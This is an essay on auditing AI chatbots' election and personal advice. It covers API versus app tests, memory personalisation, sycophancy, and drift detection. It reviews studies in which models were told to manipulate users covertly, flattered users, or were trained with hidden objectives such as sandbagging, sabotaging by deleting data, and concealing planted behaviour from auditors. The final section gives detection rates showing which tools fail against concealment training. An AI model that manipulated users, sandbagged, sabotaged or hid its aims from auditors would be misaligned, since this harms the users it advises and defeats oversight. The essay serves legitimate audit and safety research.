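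The election study that Anthropic criticised for using an API looked mainly for errors. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that researches democracy, put voters' questions to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth.

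Anthropic objected that the API may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes one such safeguard, a banner that sends users to TurboVote, a voting guide from the non-profit Democracy Works. OpenAI, by contrast, put Democracy Works' information into ChatGPT's answers. A banner could lead a voter to the right deadline even when the answer gives the wrong one, so an auditor who scores only the answer would miss the banner's benefit. IFPG compared the API with the website and found similar results, but the study was internal, so outsiders can't judge it. Anthropic could test its objection by putting IFPG's questions to the Claude app and publishing the answers.

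Companies made the same complaint in 2024, when election officials, journalists and academics tested five models on 26 questions that voters might ask. The group rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the public would not use the version tested, and Google said the testers hadn't used its consumer app, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. AP acknowledged in *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) that the method did not exactly represent how people use chatbots.

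The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the apps do better. The evidence so far suggests that the size of the gap depends on what the auditor measures. The gap is very large for direct endorsements, at least on the first request, but it may be small for factual errors if IFPG's comparison is accurate.

### What the chatbot remembers

Auditors can avoid the API by using real people's accounts. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, did this with 160 American ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered candidates'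 positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for, given a priority such as the cost of living.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers distinguish the effect of memory from chance variation by checking whether answers from different settings differed more than answers from the same setting.

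Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They saw all four answers together in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by about a tenth of a point (0.12 standard deviations) more than two answers from the same setting did.

Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is less than a tenth of a point. In 19% of comparisons, the answer with memory was closer to the user's party by a point or more, but in 14% it was further away by at least that much, so most of the movement was noise. The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, and the Republican shift could be due to chance.

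A simpler count that doesn't rely on the judges also supports the result for Democrats. Answers to Democratic users listed the Republican candidate first 56% of the time with memory off and 48% of the time with it on. But the researchers found no meaningful change in tone or in the political leaning of the cited sites, so a user who checked the links for bias would not have found an explanation for the difference.

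Personalisation mattered far less than the slant that everyone received. On news questions that CITP asked both before and after the election, the average rating was about 0.9 points towards the Democrats, more than ten times the average shift that memory caused towards a user's party. Part of this slant may reflect the events themselves, since an accurate report of a bad rally can read as hostile to the speaker. Still, an audit that ignored memory would have missed only a small part of the slant in these answers.

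That reassurance applies to single questions, most of which gave ChatGPT no new information about the person. Turning memory off also doesn't make a user anonymous, because the model may still receive a name, a rough location and details of how the person uses the service. Memory also grows over time. When participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them, its answers indicated that 41% had discussed politics, elections or government before. In a second sample after the election, the figure was 50%.

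### Who the model thinks is asking

A model can infer a person's politics from the conversation, and it may do this with auditors too. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the left-wing lean found in many audits is partly sycophancy toward the academic who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew questions, varying only what the asker said about themselves.

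For 1,540 of the Pew questions, the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move to match another. Suppose a question asks whether to spend more, the same or less on welfare, and 60% of Democrats choose more, 30% the same and 10% less, while the shares among Republicans are reversed. If the model answers "more", 30% of Democrats would have to move one step to match it and 10% would have to move two, an average of 0.5 steps across all Democrats. For Republicans the average is 1.5. Dividing by the largest possible move, two steps, gives distances of 0.25 and 0.75, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question.

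When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the models moved about eight times as far to the right for the Republican as they moved to the left for the Democrat.

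Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that this asymmetry arises because the models already assume a left-leaning asker. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the person wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-declared progressive. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that an academic was auditing them changed little, which would fit with their having already assumed it.

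Part of the asymmetry has a simpler explanation. A model that already agrees with Democrats on three out of four questions has little room to move further left and plenty to move right. Some models may also have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, whereas a model with stable views should have moved little. That pattern would also appear if the instruction brought every model to roughly the same conservative position, because the models that started furthest from it would move the most.

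The researchers' own follow-up test gives the best reason to doubt that the models lean left mostly because of guesses about the auditor. If those guesses were the main cause, a model that believed it was talking to someone else should have moved well away from the Democratic answers. The researchers tried presenting the user as an ordinary American, a retiree and a student doing homework. The first two moved the answers right by just over 0.03 on the distance scale and the student hardly moved them, while the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. The models therefore leaned left for people who stated no politics, whether or not they sounded like academics. An ordinary audit describes the advice those people get reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what a declared conservative gets.

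In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested this in conversations closer to real use. Scripted users revealed their opinions through small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The 7,500 conversations covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two LLM judges scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against those of human coders. He counted a reply that took no position as a refusal, even if the model discussed the subject at length.

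When asked about abortion, GPT-5.5 answered most users and shifted its answers towards their views. Google's open model Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, but it did not shift its answer to agree with them. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Every system agreed with the user about pizza, but five of the six did not shift their answers on climate change and Nazism. Since the systems can evidently adapt to the user on any subject, their restraint on politics must come from how their makers built or instructed them.

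An average score would hide most of these differences. On Timoneda's scale, 0 means that abortion should always be illegal and 10 means that it should always be legal. A system could average 5 by giving liberals answers that score 8 and conservatives answers that score 2, by giving everyone a balanced answer, or by always refusing, if the auditor scores refusals at the midpoint.

The two studies seem to conflict on Claude, which shifted to the right in the first and mostly declined to take sides on abortion in the second. They tested different versions of Claude, but the answer format probably matters more. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for a single letter and excluded the few replies they couldn't interpret as one, while Timoneda allowed replies that didn't pick a side. Both studies accessed the commercial models through APIs, without the instructions that the companies give the models in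 their apps, so neither shows how often the apps behave this way.

The CITP results suggest that these swings are much smaller when ChatGPT can learn a user's politics only from old chats. Its answers moved by less than a tenth of a point for such users. In the Yale study, it usually recommended a candidate once people had stated their positions. The studies measured different things, but both imply that auditors should worry most about what users say in the current conversation. Auditors can easily script those statements without using a real person's account.

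### How long a result lasts

CITP repeated its test between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same five states. It used the same set-up but put some questions, such as whom the user should have voted for, into the past tense because the election was over.

| Measure | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that suggested a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
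| Voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works | 78% | None |
| All answers that cited Ballotpedia, an election encyclopaedia | 38% | 10% |
| Average length of voting advice | 506 words | 377 words |
| Average distance of voting advice from neutral | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| Average distance of all answers from neutral | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Extra difference in slant due to memory | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
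| Shift towards the user's party | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD |

The share of voting-advice answers that suggested a candidate rose from 0.3% to 5.5%, and most of these suggestions favoured Democrats. Memory played no part in the increase, since 17 of the 34 suggestions came with memory on and 17 with it off. The effects of personalisation hardly changed, though the shift towards the user's party was no longer statistically clear. An auditor measuring only overall slant would have concluded that ChatGPT had become slightly more neutral, and would have missed the change in voting advice.

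ChatGPT stopped citing Democracy Works at the same time as it became more likely to suggest candidates. OpenAI may have designed the citations and the reluctance to suggest candidates to last only until polling day, but CITP can't show that one change caused the other. The change of tense is another possible cause, because a rule against telling people how to vote may not cover a question about how they should have voted. The researchers could have separated the two explanations if their first round had included a past-tense question about an earlier election.

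If the safeguards were tied to the election, relaxing them afterwards made sense, because nobody could act on the advice by then. An audit done in the final week of a campaign would then overstate how cautious the chatbot is during the rest of the year, including the months when many people form their opinions of the candidates.

Other results go out of date because the web changes. Shortly before the midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries repeated a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited the fact-checks, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*. The first result was out of date within days, but it revealed a lasting weakness: these tools could repeat a new falsehood before anyone had corrected it.

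A new model version can change the advice more permanently. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberal users about abortion but still agreed with conservatives. The average position stayed the same, so an audit that tracked only the average would have shown no change.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

A company can replace a model or rewrite its instructions without telling anyone. Outsiders can look for such changes by keeping the prompts and answers from the original audit, sending the same prompts again later, and estimating how likely the differences in the answers would be if nothing had changed.

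The simplest version counts only the answers that suggested a candidate, which were 36 of the 1,192 voting-advice answers in the two CITP rounds together. If ChatGPT had behaved the same way throughout, the date of an answer would have no bearing on whether it suggested a candidate. An auditor could check this with a permutation test, which randomly divides the answers into groups of 576 and 616 many times and records how often the first group receives two or fewer of the 36. A split that uneven would occur less than once in ten million shuffles.

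That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the answers aren't independent. The counts suggest that each participant supplied about four voting-advice answers, so the 34 later suggestions could have come from as few as nine participants. The auditor should therefore shuffle participants instead of answers. If one participant in the first round and nine in the second received suggestions, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The change would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but only modestly.

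Counting works only if the auditor knows what to count. A broader test compares whole answers, using any reasonable measure of how different two texts are, such as the share of words they don't have in common. The auditor calculates three averages: the distance between an old answer and a new one, between two old answers, and between two new answers. They then combine them:

D = 2 × (old to new) − (old to old) − (new to new)

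If nothing has changed, an old answer should differ from a new one about as much as answers from the same date differ from each other, and D will be close to zero. Shuffling the dates shows how large D gets by chance. CITP similarly compared answers across memory settings with answers from the same setting. To catch a change like Grok's, the auditor would need to run the test separately for liberal and conservative users.

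About 200 independent answers from each date would usually be enough to detect a large change like the rise in ChatGPT's suggestions. Detecting a change in a rare fault takes far more. If invented scandals rose from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 500, an auditor would need about 23,500 answers from each date for an 80% chance of noticing. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who tested an unchanged chatbot every week at the 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold prevents most of these but requires more answers to detect the same change.

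A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but it doesn't show that the company has changed the model. The cause could be new instructions, a lost data source or different search results. An auditor can rule out some of these by turning off web search and asking questions that don't depend on the news. The API makes this easier, but a test there may miss changes the company makes only to the app. A voter needs to know whether the advice has changed, whatever the reason, so the auditor should test the app first and use the API to look for the cause.

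These tests also assume that the company treats the auditor like anyone else. A company that recognised the old prompts could send them to the old model and everyone else's questions to a new one. New prompts would avoid this, but the auditor would have no old answers to compare the new ones with. For open models such as Gemma, the auditor can keep a copy of the audited version and use it to generate reference answers to new prompts. For ChatGPT, Claude and other closed models, the auditor could collect answers to a large set of prompts during the original audit, publish only some of the prompts, and send the rest again later from ordinary users' accounts.

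## How can an audit tell manipulation from honest advice?

An audit that counts recommendations can show that a chatbot favours one candidate, but not how it persuades people. A chatbot that describes a candidate's record and one that exploits voters' fears may lead the same number of people to choose that candidate. To tell them apart, auditors measure propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, such as inventing a deadline or making the user feel guilty. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or choices change after they talk to it.

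Suppose 1,000 undecided voters consult each of two advisers about the election for governor. The first warns every voter that her family will suffer if she chooses wrongly, and five voters change their minds. The second accurately describes each candidate's record on energy bills, and 200 change their minds. An audit that measured only efficacy would make the second adviser look more dangerous, although it only gave people good reasons. Measuring only propensity would identify the first as the manipulator, but would not show that it had almost no effect. A third adviser that left out one candidate's record might pass a check on its wording, because there would be no suspicious phrase to count.

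Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that a failed attempt at manipulation still wrongs the person, because it is meant to bypass their ability to reason. They therefore treat the attempt and its result as separate harms. The law may require evidence of both. For example, the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a regulator could not rely on the wording of a chatbot's replies alone.

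### Testing both on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. This was not an independent audit because they tested their own company's model, but they published their protocols, which an outside auditor could reuse.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a national proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects.

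About a third of the participants then read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly told to win them over to one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques with half of these people, and not to invent information or deceive with the other half.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and made choices that appeared to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment, which would go to a campaign group, into their chosen fund or towards a trial of their chosen supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end, but participants believed that they were deciding about real money. The researchers' counts give these percentages:

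| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a secret goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: hardened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: hardened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
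| Health: hardened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides cover only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI. Everyone else counted as hardening their view if they moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale.

Gemini influenced people most in finance and least in health, where the version with only a secret goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. People also changed their opinions more readily than they gave money. The increase in donations could be due to chance, but the share of people who signed a petition rose clearly, from 34% with the cards to 39% and 40% with the two versions of the AI.

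These comparisons depend heavily on the cards, which were themselves one-sided. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, and they persuaded more people than the cards in the other two domains. Gemini's poor result in health may partly reflect the comparison with these more persuasive cards. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

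Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy experiments, Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition or give up money, even though fewer of them became firmer in their views. An auditor who measured only opinions would have underestimated the effect on their behavior.

### Did the manipulative techniques work?

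To measure propensity, the researchers had an LLM judge look for eight cues in Gemini's replies, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). They did this only for the policy experiments, where they had validated the judge. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a secret goal.

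The first version therefore used cues more than three times as often, but it changed only slightly more minds, 49% against 46%. That gap could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about ten percentage points, so they don't prove that the techniques were useless. In conversations about health, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether they caused the increase.

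Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations that contained a particular cue. People were less likely to change when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on people or institutions around the user. The researchers corrected an earlier version of this analysis after finding an error in their data filtering, and they did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested. They also didn't assign the cues at random. If Gemini appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, guilt would be linked to less change even if it had no effect.

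An auditor therefore can't use a count of cues to predict how many people a chatbot will sway. The count also misses some manipulation. Both versions of Gemini hid their aim, which is manipulative in itself, but none of the eight cues covers this. If an adviser secretly worked for one side and gave only true arguments for it, its reply would add nothing to the count.

Participants did not reliably notice either. When asked whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective on the policy, they rated the version with a secret goal 3.7 out of 5 on average and the version told to manipulate 3.5.

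High efficacy is just as hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have done well in finance because a conversation helped people understand the funds better than cards could. If so, some of the people who changed their choice had learned something. The study could have tested this by adding a group who talked to an AI that argued for the same fund but disclosed that aim. If the AI that hid its aim persuaded no more people than the one that disclosed it, hiding the aim would have added nothing to its effect. The existing comparison with flip cards measures persuasion of every kind, so adding this one would bring an audit closer to measuring manipulation.

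The judge is another weak point. It was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and the raters saw no cue in three out of ten replies that it flagged. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the lay raters was slightly below zero. The comparison between 30.3% and 8.8% probably holds, because the same judge scored both versions and the gap is wide. The 8.8% on its own is much less certain, since milder manipulation is likely to involve more borderline cases.

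### Conversations with simulated users

Experiments on this scale are expensive, and ethics rules limit how hard researchers can push a real person. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by having a language model play the user. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among emotional support, unclear rules, consumer advice, civic participation (contested public issues) and life planning (choices with long-term consequences). In one consumer scenario, someone about to retire who cannot accept any loss has to choose between bank deposits and riskier investments.

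Each conversation lasts four turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, with a set personality and weaknesses. The model under test receives a description of those weaknesses and a hidden target that it is told never to mention. Before each reply, it writes private notes on its strategy, which the simulated user cannot see. A judge, also GPT-4o, then reads the notes and replies and scores each of 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

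The notes can show the judge the aim behind a reply, which the wording alone may not reveal. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's ordinary replies would have to infer that aim from patterns across many conversations.

Yue and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, clearly above the other nine. Scores were highest for life planning, consumer advice and civic participation, where a typical conversation contained more than five strategies. The most common strategies were flattery or excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. No model flatly denied a fact the user had described, so an audit that looked only for blatant lies would have missed most of what the judge found.

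But the set-up makes some of these strategies almost unavoidable. A model given a hidden target and told not to mention it can hardly avoid concealing its aim, so a high score for feigned neutrality partly measures obedience. The judge is also told that one extra sentence of empathy can count as manipulation and that it should not give a zero lightly, which pushes scores up. CogManip is therefore better evidence of how models behave when someone gives them an agenda than of how often ordinary advice is manipulative.

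The instructions mattered more for some models than for others. When the researchers told DeepSeek V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point. GPT-5.4 influenced the simulated user about the same amount whichever instructions it received.

To check the judge's labels, the researchers trained 14 people and had them score 1,680 conversations from six of the models, with two people scoring each conversation independently. Some annotators used almost the whole range from 0 to 120, while the judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40. The researchers therefore rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread, and the rescaled scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's.

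Yue and colleagues take this as support for the judge's reliability, and it does show that the judge and the annotators responded to some of the same things. But a correlation of 0.459 means the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' scores. Rescaling also removed any disagreement about how manipulative the conversations were overall, so the check can't show whether 30 points is a lot. The labels are good enough to compare averages over 1,000 conversations, but not to decide whether a particular piece of advice was manipulative.

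CogManip's measure of efficacy is weaker still. The judge rates how well the simulated user kept its independence, and this rating falls steeply as the manipulation score rises (a correlation of −0.89). The same judge gives both scores after reading the same conversation, so it may lower the independence rating just because the manipulation was heavy. The simulated user also has instructions to waver 30–60% of the time when the AI targets its weaknesses. The result partly reflects that instruction and is weak evidence of how often a real person would give in.

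Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy test with simulated users. The share of replies with a cue then rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the version told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the version with only a secret goal. They think simulated users probably behave differently from real ones. When they gave the model no secret goal and asked it only to help the simulated user decide, the share was 1.9%. This condition is the closest to ordinary use, and the result suggests that most of the manipulation in such tests comes from the goal researchers supply.

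### Flattery in personal advice

Sycophancy can distort a personal decision even when the adviser has no hidden goal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

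They then ran two experiments to test how such agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

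Both experiments used seven-point scales. People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the critical version. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by about half a point, or 10%. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower. This may be partly because the flattering version was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

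These figures compare a flattering adviser with a critical one. No third group talked to a balanced adviser, or to nobody, so the figures can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The live experiment also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The researchers heard only one side of each real conflict, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads, because independent readers had already judged the person in them to be at fault.

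People still preferred the flattering version. In both experiments they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical version. An audit that relied on user ratings could therefore reward the adviser that served people worse. A company that trained its model on those ratings could unintentionally make it more flattering.

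### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that flattery changes people's judgement, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they could use its records. They used one Claude model to screen out clearly irrelevant conversations, another to classify the rest, and software to summarise groups of similar ones, without reading the conversations themselves.

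They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower the user:

- Reality distortion, where the AI could leave someone with false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral decisions to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion, where someone lets the AI make or carry out personal choices, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as it wrote it.

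The classifier rated each from none to severe. It also looked for four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user treats the AI as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But the risk was concentrated in areas where people seek personal advice. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, as did around 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure for software development was below 1%.

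These percentages measure potential, not manipulation as such. A user who asks "Should I leave?" and gets a direct answer may fall into the second category, even if the advice is honest and right. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

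In a separate set of conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, while those who showed regret about an action gave lower ones. Real users, like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, often approved of advice that may have harmed them.

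The researchers checked the classifier against human labels and report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms could also inflate the rate of severe cases, which is 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms. The first screening step, however, missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which could make the rates too low. The contrast between relationships and software is large enough to hold despite a good deal of error, but the exact rates are less reliable, and Sharma and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as precise.

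### Evidence that only the company holds

Conversation logs can reveal things that an outside auditor would struggle to reproduce. Many of the severe cases developed over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and distorted beliefs usually grew as the conversation went on. By comparison, CogManip stops after four turns, and Cheng and colleagues' chats stop after eight. The logs also include people who return all day for permission to shower or eat, and few auditors would think to invent such a user.

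Normally only the company can examine these records. Sharma and colleagues published their categories and classifier instructions, so OpenAI or Google could run the same analysis. But an outsider can't repeat it on the same conversations, check which ones the company included, or run it on a rival's logs. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so an auditor who arrived a year later would find most of the evidence gone.

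There are strong reasons to keep the logs closed. The logs include accounts of abuse, suicidal thoughts and debts, and names or details left in after redaction could identify a person. Many also describe a partner or relative who never agreed to be in them. If people expected strangers to read their conversations, some of those most in need of help might stop asking for it.

The measures that protect users also make the findings harder to check. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the automatic summaries did not always match the underlying conversations. Only someone with access to those conversations could have discovered this. Readers of the published summaries have to trust that the researchers caught the important mistakes.

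An auditor could reduce this reliance on trust without full access. It could script some harmless and some seriously distorted conversations, hold them with Claude through ordinary accounts, and then ask Anthropic how its classifier had rated them. This would expose nobody's private life, and it would test the classifier on cases where the auditor knew the answer. It would not show whether the company had counted its other conversations fairly. To check that, the auditor could ask several thousand users for permission to read their conversations and compare its own ratings with the company's. The partners those users complain about would have had no say, so the auditor should publish only totals. Volunteers may also differ from other users, but a company's published rate would still be far more credible if an outsider had checked a few thousand of the conversations behind it.

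## Can auditors find an agenda that someone has planted?

The surest way to test a checker is to give it cases whose answers someone else already knows. Researchers test whole audits this way by training a model to pursue a hidden aim or hold back certain knowledge, then asking auditors to find what was planted without telling them what it is.

An ordinary audit can't measure its own detection rate. If auditors look for a secret loyalty in ChatGPT and find none, there may be none, or they may have missed it. If they examine ten models with planted loyalties and find the loyalty in six, their detection rate is 60%, at least for loyalties like these. A complete test also includes models with no secret loyalty, to show how often auditors report one that isn't there.

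### The first exercises

Most later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, even by doing things people don't want. This aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Four teams then looked for the single aim behind the habits, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the tools that had enabled auditors to find the aim worked by helping them trace the habits back to the training data. Someone with only the chat app could not have traced the habits this way.

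In another 2025 exercise, one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify them with ten methods, some of which used the models' internals. None of the methods worked reliably.

Anthropic later tested its own pre-release audit, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who was given two hours to read the results classified all five models correctly.

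The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but lost them when it averaged and summarised them with thousands of others. Catching the saboteurs was harder than usual because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Still, an auditor of political advice could miss a rare but blatant case in the same way.

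Catching three saboteurs out of three is only limited evidence that the audit is reliable, because an audit that catches just 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't train the saboteurs to hide, whereas someone planting a political agenda presumably would train the model to hide it.

### Detection rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure detection rates more precisely. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several resemble faults in an adviser: deferring to users when they are wrong, trying to make users emotionally attached, opposing AI regulation, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

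The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations that showed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

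| What the auditor could do besides chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Chat | 35.5% |
| Read summaries of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Have the model continue many raw texts | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, many times | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's replies, many times | Control of the input format | 51.6% |
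| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of the situation in which it learned to hide its behaviour. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which ordinary questioning rarely exposed. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. It found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the weaker concealment training.

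Sheshadri and colleagues call these three tools black-box because they don't look inside the model. But chat apps don't normally let people enter unformatted text or write the start of a reply. For an outsider with only the app, the relevant figure is closer to 35.5%.

The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Continuing raw text worked in 87% and 83% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because the task resembled their training. The overall rate therefore implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. When those conversation-trained models also had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a real hidden agenda would resemble, but a company that wanted its adviser to favour a sponsor could easily train it on example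 conversations.

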